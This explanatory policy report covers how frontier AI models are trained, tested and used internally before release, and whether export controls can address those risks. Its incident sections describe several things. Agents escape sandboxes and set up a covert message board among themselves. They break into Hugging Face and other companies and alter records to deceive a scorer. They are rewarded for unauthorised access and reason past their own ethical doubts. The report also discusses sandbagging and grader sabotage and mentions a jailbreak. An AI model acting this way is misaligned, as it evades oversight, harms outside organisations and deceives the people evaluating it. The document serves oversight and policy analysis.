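# Regulating frontier AI risks that arise during internal development and testing, before release

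## What happens to a frontier model before it is released?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It can write software, answer questions and operate a computer. The few companies that train these models, called developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Weeks or months usually pass between when a new model first works and when customers can try it. During that time, the developer keeps training the model, tests it, and often lets its own staff use it.

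Most rules for advanced AI take effect when the developer releases the model, sells it or sends it abroad. In 2026 unreleased or restricted models from several developers broke into outside organisations during training and testing, before any such rule applied. The main tools aimed at distribution are export controls, which require a licence before sensitive technology goes abroad, and staged release, in which a developer opens a model to successively wider groups of users with checks between the stages. Can such tools address risks that arise inside the developer's own systems? If not, what would rules for training, testing and internal work have to require, who could check that developers followed them, and what would the rules cost? The answers depend largely on what developers do with a model before release.

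### Training

The first and longest stretch of training is pretraining. The developer gathers an enormous body of text and has the model predict, over and over, what comes next. After each batch of predictions a training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, so that later predictions err less. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, lists the ingredients in that case: public information from the web, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning material that other models generated. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests.)

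After pretraining, a model can continue text but is a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into a useful one. A large part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training program rewards it for results. To fix a bug, for example, the model reads the files, runs commands, edits the code and runs it again. An automatic grader scores the outcome, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. All this happens in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions from affecting other systems.

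The step from pretraining to reinforcement learning matters for regulation because the model can then take harmful actions before any customer has seen it. In pretraining, the model outputs predictions, which the training program scores and discards, but in reinforcement learning its output runs as commands on a real computer. From then on, the developer relies on the sandbox to keep a harmful action from affecting anything outside it.

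People also review only part of a model's training. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of training. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised them and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Researchers then read summaries and related transcripts.

### Checkpoints and capability tests

During training, the developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint (Anthropic calls it a "snapshot"). Each checkpoint is a complete model that staff can run, test or modify while training continues from the same weights. So several versions of a model exist before release, and some differ on purpose. For example, Anthropic made a "helpful-only" version of Mythos Preview that has no safeguards.

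Developers use two main kinds of safeguards. They train models to refuse harmful requests, and they add classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations and can block them. Both interfere with capability tests, which measure what a model can do at its strongest. If a tester asks for help with a dangerous virus and the model declines, the tester has measured the refusal training and learned little about the model's knowledge of virology. That knowledge still matters because safeguards fail. Users find wordings that get past them, and someone who steals the weights can train the refusals away, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*.

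Developers therefore try to measure the most a model can do. In its tests on chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview search tools and software for long, multi-step tasks, let it reason at length, and rewrote its prompts after studying failures. It ran the automated tests on several checkpoints and on the helpful-only version, then reported the highest score from any of them. This is sound practice for measurement, but it means that a test of hacking ability, for example, deliberately combines a model at full strength with reduced safeguards, so the sandbox has to provide most of the protection.

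In an uplift trial, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous assistance from it. Both take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic ran them on a helpful-only version of an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview. It argues from the automated scores that this checkpoint had comparable risk-relevant abilities to the final model. That argument is reasonable, but it is weakened by Anthropic's report that Mythos Preview saturates many of its most concrete, objectively scored tests, because a test can't distinguish two checkpoints that both score near the maximum.

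Safety work is one reason staff also use versions that refuse little or nothing outside of formal capability tests. Anthropic audits a new model by having a second model play an investigator, which probes it across 2,300 sessions drawn from about 1,150 scenarios, many of them attempts at misuse. The investigator sometimes has to pose as a criminal, and for one set of these sessions Anthropic used a variant of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced guardrails. For another set, it used Mythos Preview to investigate itself. But Delaney and colleagues warn that insider access to helpful-only variants substantially increases the potential for misuse.

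### Work inside the company

Internal use, which some writers call "internal deployment", means using a model inside the company that built it, for example to write code or do AI research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Delaney and colleagues use a wider definition, which includes models already sold to the public that staff run with fewer filters, greater capabilities or broader access. The wider definition is more useful for judging risk because a public model with its filters off differs from the product customers know.

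Internal use of AI models is extensive. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) reports that by 2025 Google was generating over a quarter of its new code with AI and encouraging its engineers to use an internal-only coding assistant trained on the company's own data. Models used by employees may also have access to the training infrastructure, other models' weights or the security controls, which no customer's model gets. Several firms use models internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

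Of the models used inside a company before the public heard of them, Mythos Preview has the best-documented dates. Anthropic opened an early version to internal use on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later. Delaney and colleagues correctly say "at least six weeks", because the 42 days leave out the earlier training and a 24-hour review during which only a small group could use the model.

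Figures for other models are less certain. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, by Acharya and Delaney, says the most powerful systems normally spend months inside the company before release. OpenAI had GPT-4 for roughly six months before its public launch in 2023. Delaney and colleagues think the period has since shortened and cite three weeks of outside testing for GPT-5, but they note that this covers only METR's access and that OpenAI may have tested the model for longer. It is hard to tell from this evidence whether the gap is shrinking.

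### Stages that overlap

Before release, a developer trains, tests and uses a frontier model at the same time. Anthropic's staff were already working with early versions of Mythos Preview while the company was still training it, and the company adjusted the training several times in response to behaviour it had seen in use. On the same day, a single checkpoint can write code for an engineer, be tested on biology and serve as the starting point for further training. A newer version can replace it a few weeks later with no public announcement.

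Developers also use models to develop other models. Opus 4.6 reviewed the training of Mythos Preview, and other models generated some of its training data. This makes it hard to say whether "the model" passed its tests before staff began to use it, since the answer depends on which checkpoint was tested and with which safeguards. A later version may have abilities that the tested one lacked.

Some versions are never released. Developers use helpful-only variants for research and have every reason not to release them. It is less clear whether companies will also withhold their best models. Delaney and Acharya see a growing incentive to do so, since a model that speeds up AI research would also help rivals who bought access to it. Stix and colleagues expect a growing number of systems to stay internal, possibly for as long as they are in use. Both are forecasts, and companies also have an incentive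 to release models to earn revenue from customers. Delayed release, however, has already happened. In August 2025 OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on problems from the most prestigious mathematics competition, and Delaney and Acharya reported that the public would wait months for it.

A developer can hold back one of these steps and go ahead with another. In late 2026 Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It had also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*. A ban on release alone would have left the decisions about pretraining and internal deployment to the company.

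### Release, and what triggers a rule

Release means giving anyone outside the developer access to a model, whether by download, paid service or limited partner access. For example, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too capable at hacking for general availability and offered it to selected organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. A developer can also release one model in more than one form. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of the same underlying model with different levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1, the one for general use, has extra restrictions in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

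Under such a broad definition, a model can be released before it is announced. Some outside pilot users had early versions of Mythos Preview before 7 April, so the six weeks measure the time from wide internal use to public announcement. Anthropic may have had exclusive access to the model for less time than that.

AI rules differ in what triggers them. A distribution rule applies when a model, or access to it, passes to someone outside the developer or to a foreign person. A development rule applies when a developer trains, tests or internally uses a model, whether or not it ever releases the model.

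Suppose a company trains a model in March, gives it to its engineers in April and sells access from June. A distribution rule might require a licence before a customer abroad can use the model, which could block a customer who meant to attack a bank. But the rule could not stop a badly built sandbox from letting the model onto the open internet in March, because the company had not yet transferred anything to anyone. A development rule might require the company to check the sandbox's network isolation before training starts. That rule would apply even if the company later dropped its plan to sell, but it would not require anyone to vet the customer in June. A rule cannot prevent harm that happens before the event that triggers it, and even a well-timed rule can be ineffective if it only requires the company to file a form.

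Rules that apply before a product reaches the market are common in other fields. Delaney and Acharya point to laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, which are regulated even though they have nothing to sell, and Stix and colleagues find similar controls on new chemicals and pesticides. The comparison is imperfect because a laboratory usually knows which organism it is handling, whereas a developer finds out what a model can do partly by training and testing it. A rule on development may therefore have to apply before anyone knows how dangerous the model is.

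Some developers now want such rules, at least in outline. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Amodei's proposal would require companies to assess the risks before they begin training a new frontier model and before they deploy it internally, both of which happen before release.

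Distribution rules can influence what happens before release. A developer that expects a strict review at release has a reason to build better sandboxes and keep better records from the start, and a regulator could make those records a condition of approval. But this incentive depends on the developer wanting to release the model, so it doesn't apply to versions the company intends to keep for itself.

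## How can an unreleased model cause harm, and what has gone wrong so far?

Testing before sale is enough for most products, because the main risk is to the buyer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that powerful AI is different, because a company that merely holds such a model, or uses it in-house, can endanger people who have never dealt with the company. METR worried that models could be stolen, be misused by employees, or pursue goals nobody gave them. Stix and colleagues, writing for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, and several researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) have since described these dangers in more detail. They also examine a danger that METR mentioned only briefly, that a company could gain great power by secretly using AI to speed up its own research.

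That makes five routes from an unreleased model to harm outside the company. In 2026 developers and testers repeatedly documented one of them, a model acting outside its task. The case for the other four still rests entirely or mostly on argument.

### Theft of the weights

Once trained, a frontier model is a set of files on the developer's servers. To steal it, a thief has to break into the network or recruit someone who already has access, then copy the files and move them to other hardware. The developer's classifiers and monitoring don't cover the stolen copy. The thief can use it for attacks or for their own AI research.

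METR points out that the risk of someone stealing a model's weights is hard to reverse. A company can end the danger from its staff's use of a model by switching the model off, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as the company keeps them.

Delaney and colleagues think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. But Acharya and Delaney argue that internal models may be well ahead of public ones in hacking, biotechnology and AI research, which makes them a prime target for foreign governments. They also argue that the industry's current security is probably too weak to stop such attackers. This is plausible, but none of the 2026 incidents described below involved stolen weights.

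### Misuse by insiders

An employee or contractor may be able to do harm with an unreleased model without stealing anything. Suppose a researcher doing legitimate safety work has access to a helpful-only version of a new model, which doesn't refuse harmful requests. The researcher could ask it to plan a cyberattack or solve a problem in making a pathogen, and the company may not run its customer-facing filters on internal accounts. A safety test just before release would come too late to prevent this.

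Delaney and colleagues analyse the danger as a matter of means, motive and opportunity, all of which are required for harm. To judge the means, they propose that developers compare the internal model with public ones. This is sensible, because an insider gains little from an internal model that is no better than a public one. They also consider insiders who work with a foreign government or a criminal group, and those who tamper with the model itself.

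Companies can reduce the opportunity for insider misuse by vetting staff and limiting access. These measures don't address METR's further objection that the public would probably not want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use extremely powerful systems. Each incident below began with an authorised test or training run, so insider misuse is also a risk supported by argument rather than by these incidents.

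### Models that act outside their task

An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. If an obstacle such as a missing file keeps it from reaching the goal its developer set, it may try one workaround after another. If one of these takes it out of the sandbox and nobody is watching, its next commands run on somebody else's computer. This can happen even if the agent has no long-term plan or hostility to people.

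METR warned in 2025 that such behaviour could occur even while a company was still training a model. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) suggests treating models somewhat like employees, because a model, like a human insider, may pursue a goal the organisation did not intend (researchers call such a model misaligned). The paper sorts the behaviour into categories that US government guidance on insider threats already uses, such as sabotage and unauthorised disclosure.

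In the most serious version, called self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights out of the company. The result would resemble a theft, except that there might be no person to arrest. Among the 2026 incidents below, developers have reported agents leaving their sandboxes and breaking into other organisations, but no self-exfiltration.

### Sabotage of AI research

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) considers what could go wrong once agents do most of a developer's research and engineering. It sets the threshold at the point where a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. A misaligned agent might then interfere with safety work to hide its misalignment. For example, if a developer uses one model to grade another's behaviour, the grader could leave harmful behaviour out of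 its reports.

Delaney and colleagues describe how a model could pass flaws on to its successors. A model often helps produce the training data, practice tasks and tests for the next one. If it corrupts them, its successor may inherit the flaw and then help build the model after that. The damage could compound over several generations and be hard to detect. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test to hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

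Companies already use models in such roles, but much of the evidence that models would abuse those roles comes from constructed situations. In summer 2026 Anthropic ran simulations to look for serious misalignment in models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. Researchers can use such simulations to show that a model is capable of harmful conduct, but they learn little about how often it occurs in ordinary work because they are looking for bad behaviour.

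### Hidden acceleration

The fifth route could lead to harm even if every model did exactly what its developer wanted. Stix and colleagues note that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers in an AI company. A company that automates their work can build its next model faster, and that better model speeds up the work again. The leading company pulls further ahead and has a growing incentive to keep its best system to itself. Outsiders see only the released products, so they may not notice how much power the company is gaining until it can disrupt democratic institutions.

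There is some evidence for the first step. In late 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to AI itself. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic revealed in August that it had a model more capable than Mythos 5.

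However, the concentration of power is still a forecast. The public knows both facts because Anthropic disclosed them or let outsiders in, so this acceleration was not hidden. Rivals that use similar tools could also still catch up with a company that doubles its pace.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the intrusion to May, when the company began reinforcement learning on several research models it did not intend to release. One of them, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, later carried out most of the intrusion. It was comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Only a small number of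 staff used it, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026).

The incident began on 8 May, when an AI agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files stored online. The agent had no internet access, so the task was impossible as written, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent searched for the files through an internal service, failed to find them, and left a file of its own there. On 12 May another agent left the first unauthorised message there, a note asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found such notes the next day and added more, using the service as a message board. By 26 May the isolation had failed and agents had reached the open internet.

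Staff had three chances to stop what followed. In late May an internal team saw the messages and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy activity crashed the internal service. OpenAI opened a security incident, closed the routes it knew about and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. But the leaders of that response did not know that the message board existed or grasp how much it mattered, and tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

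The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software weakness and retrieve a hidden answer. On 9 July an agent looking for solutions broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. On 10 July agents obtained working credentials for Hugging Face. On 11 July they were running their own commands on its servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access across several groups of its machines. Axios reports that they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. From 13 July they also attacked OpenAI's research network, where they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

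Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its systems and announced the breach on 16 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried that the breach had affected its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's network led to an investigation. Investigators connected that activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is true of the activity on its own network, but according to the company's later timeline, the discovery came three days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

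The disclosure came ten days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and 70 days after the first unauthorised message. The 70-day interval is more useful for judging OpenAI's oversight, because the agents had been breaking the company's rules for two months before they harmed anyone outside it.

The agents may have attacked another company during a test partly because they could not solve their tasks. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have no solution. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Agents that could solve their task had little reason to seek help, while those that could not kept going and took greater risks. However, the figures don't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of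 time spent working. OpenAI also found that the agents driving the incident used an enormous amount of reasoning effort, and an agent that works for longer has more chances to find the message board.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate independently. Forlini reports that they identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it, and not to steal the answers, as is commonly believed. By then the agents could already produce a flag for any task, but they expected the scorer to reject a flag that they had not found in the intended way. Some agents also altered the records of their own actions to deceive the scorer. OpenAI reached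 a similar conclusion and added that its version of the scorer didn't check how a flag was found, so the agents gained nothing from these efforts.

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* counts tampering with a task or a system as sabotage, and the agents that altered records did both. But OpenAI does not report that they interfered with another model's training or with safety research, which is the outcome Delaney and colleagues fear.

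Because this was a capability test, OpenAI had lowered the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks and left its classifiers off. It ran monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, on many training runs and most internal coding, but not on these tests. OpenAI believes its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company improved its monitors after studying this incident.

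### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, models reached the internet and broke into the systems of three real organisations in total. The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, like those in ExploitGym, in environments supplied by Irregular, a security-testing company. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

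In the first case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. When Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional target, it attacked the real one in four separate runs, obtaining credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. In all four runs, it eventually identified the system as real but continued.

In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if this were the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026.

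In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it found evidence that the target was unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because only its newest model stopped, but it warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its Muse models had hacked a company during a test by Irregular, and blamed a misconfiguration that gave the model internet access. On 18 September Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies in May during a test of its hacking abilities. KTVU reports that Google disclosed this after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two.

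All these models broke into other organisations during tests of their hacking ability. The cases differ more in how they became known.

| Case | Was the model unreleased? | Safeguards during the test | Who noticed | Time from intrusion to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Internal Model 1, yes; GPT‑5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part | Fewer refusals, no customer classifiers, no monitoring of reasoning | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 10 days |
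| Anthropic: three organisations | The research model, yes; unclear for the other two | Safety training in place, no customer classifiers or monitoring | Anthropic, in a review of old runs | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Meta: one company | Probably; Axios describes pre-deployment testing | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google: three companies | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear; Google disclosed after a newspaper's inquiry | 110 to 140 days |

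Internal Model 1 and Anthropic's research model are the only models in these cases that their developers clearly never meant to release. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes the research model as not intended for general release. Anthropic dates its earliest incidents to April but does not date each run, so customers may already have had Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 when they occurred. A model's commercial status seems to have mattered less than the test conditions. For example, GPT‑5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, repeated one of the attacks on Hugging Face and copied private test data into a public dataset.

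Other incidents probably remain unknown. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had noticed nothing, and Anthropic looked only because of OpenAI's public disclosure. Even a known attack can be hard to trace to its source. In September, AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website. The research lab Transluce found tactics consistent with those of earlier OpenAI agents but, according to KTVU, would not confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

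### Misconfigured tests or misaligned models?

Much of this looks like ordinary bad security. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment (the harness is the software that gives a model its tasks and tools). In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model's task is to break into a machine, and the targets are normally realistic. A model that has been told it is offline therefore has some reason to treat everything it finds as part of the exercise. The models used basic techniques on badly protected systems, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked these actions.

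One can read the OpenAI case the same way. The company overlooked what one of its own teams had seen, let a test continue after an alert and ran it without monitors it already had. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. That tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, so the setting must explain a good deal of the behavior.

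Some observers also distrusted OpenAI's dramatic presentation. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow (*Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, 2026) that the company's July statement was obviously a public-relations announcement first and an admission of fault second. His suspicion is fair, because a story about a model too capable to contain also advertises the model. But it explains less well OpenAI's August account, which contains a good deal that no company would choose to advertise.

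The most important of those admissions concerns a training run that had contributed to Internal Model 1. OpenAI reviewed the run and found that agents had increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to access, often when their proper tools were missing or broken. Sometimes they succeeded. One agent, told to recreate a piece of software, gained unauthorised access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. The automatic grader scored only the result, so training made this kind of behaviour more likely. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common over the run. When the model faced a very hard test in July, it may therefore have already learned that going beyond its permitted access earns rewards.

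It is hard to blame the sandbox alone, because the gap in it was open to all the agents and only some went through. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they were attacking a real company, just as Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure and paused, then continued when another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Others read the message board, described what was happening as clearly unethical and refused to join.

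OpenAI says only that training "may have contributed", and it is right to be cautious. It found the pattern in hindsight and has not reported training a comparable model without the faulty tasks to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR and Redwood can't confirm the finding either, because OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, long after that training began. Still, OpenAI did find agents receiving rewards for going out of bounds, and a better sandbox alone would probably not remove a tendency learned that way.

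Anthropic has since moved towards this view of its own incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after Anthropic's first account, still described a failure of operational security but added two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, as when Mythos 5 reasoned its way to the conclusion that the real internet was a simulation. The other was a willingness to take harmful actions. The post also mentions a test in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, as reported on 4 August by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The model was again running without its cyber safeguards, but misconfiguration cannot explain this case because the testers had given it internet access on purpose.

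In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". This failure is a serious problem for any rule that relies on a developer's tests, because Anthropic had audited these models but learned of the behaviour only by rereading old transcripts after another company's models had been caught misbehaving. Anthropic is now repairing or removing training environments that reward misbehaviour, the same kind of fault that OpenAI found in its own training.

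## Can export controls address risks inside the developer's own systems?

In June 2026, the US government used export law to restrict two frontier models from Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those who worked at Anthropic. It therefore applied inside the developer, but it only restricted who could use the models. Anthropic's American staff could still train, test and use both.

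### How export controls work

An export control requires a person to get a licence before transferring a controlled item to a recipient. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system for products with both civilian and military uses. Congress gave Commerce this power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and BIS sets out the details in the Export Administration Regulations.

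Suppose an American company wants to ship AI chips to a data centre in Malaysia. It looks up the chip's classification number in the regulations, which shows what controls apply. It then considers the destination, the recipient and the intended use. If the rules require a licence, the company applies to BIS, which can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. For some items and destinations, BIS starts from a presumption of refusal.

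US export controls cover much more than goods shipped from the United States. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that they apply to American products, foreign products with more than a minimal share of American content, and some foreign products that rely on American technology or equipment. A company may need a licence to move an item between two foreign countries, or between two parties in the same country. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the controls also cover software and non-public technical data.

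A transfer inside the United States can also count as an export. If a company in San Francisco shows controlled technical data to an engineer who is an Indian citizen, the law treats this as an export to India. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it is the main way export law can affect a developer's internal work.

BIS usually writes its controls as general rules, but it can also tell a single company, in an "is-informed" letter, that certain transfers now need a licence. The letter can take effect at once, without publication or public comment.

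### The 2025 rule on model weights

In January 2025 BIS created an export control specifically for model weights as part of the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that also restricted chips. The control covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations, counting any later fine-tuning. BIS did not think any existing model met the criteria but expected the most advanced models to do so soon. Sending the weights to any country would require a licence, which BIS would refuse by default for most destinations.

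The rule exempted weights that a developer had published online, but sending even one copy of unpublished weights to a customer abroad could require a licence. Exempting published weights makes some sense because BIS cannot control the spread of a file that anyone can already download. The rule also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most powerful published one, so it would have covered fewer closed models as published ones were trained with more operations. The need for a licence therefore did not depend directly on how dangerous a model was.

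BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with its AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule in the meantime. The control on weights therefore stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. BIS removed it in an interim rule released on 16 November 2026, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports. The interim rule took effect on 19 November, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

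Enforcing the rule would have made little difference to the risks of internal development. The rule covered models based on how much training they had received, but its control on weights imposed no duty on a developer until the developer transferred them. OpenAI could have trained Internal Model 1, the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, far past the threshold and kept it in an American data centre without applying for a licence.

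### The letters of June 2026

The Anthropic case began with a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that a researcher at Amazon found it in Fable 5 and that Amazon's chief executive told the administration about it. Officials feared that Fable's users could access the hacking abilities of Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. One official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

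Anthropic received the letter on 12 June, days after the two models came out. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to end access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers, including Americans.

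Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to take Fable off the market altogether and knew that Anthropic could comply in no other way. This is an inference about motives, but it has some support. The same official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which is a reason to keep it from everyone.

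The Commerce Department did not publish the letter. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds in it. A section of the 2018 Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a provision of the regulations allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. A jailbreak that any user might find has no obvious connection with foreign military intelligence. Hoefer mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which would fit the second ground better, but the report has a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the matter.

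On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter. It exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not exempt Fable 5. On paper, Anthropic's foreign staff could now work with Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5, which had more safeguards.

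That oddity lasted four days, until the department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, according to Gold in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in July Mythos was still available only to approved American institutions.

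### Was the order lawful?

The main legal objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. A customer in Canada who queries Fable 5 gets an answer but never receives the weights, which stay on a server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that remote access to software is not an export as long as the provider hands over no source code or technology. Mayer Brown, on Mondaq, says that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still has them on its website.

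Mayer Brown raises two further problems. The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use another item. A machine's blueprints qualify because a manufacturer needs them to build it, but the letter did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was required. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, whereas the letter covered every foreign person. The firm accepts, however, that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding a risk.

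This dispute also affects internal use. If the older opinions are right, a foreign employee who only types prompts into a model probably receives no export, though one who can copy the weights might. A control based on those opinions would cover far fewer of a developer's staff than the June letter did.

Congress has considered giving the Commerce Department the power that the letter assumed. The Remote Access Security Act would allow BIS to require licences when foreign persons use controlled items over a network. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Its Senate sponsors argue that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access, according to the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

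The Remote Access Security Act had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In early December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three other bills on chip exports to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. If the Act does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

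BIS supported the bill, which suggests that it doubted its own authority, though an agency may also want Congress to confirm a power it believes it already has. BIS has since issued a November rule that restricts remote access to advanced chips without any change in the statute, and WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the law allows all of this. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) adds that BIS now claims its restrictions have covered such access since 2023, which may surprise companies that rented out chips believing this was legal.

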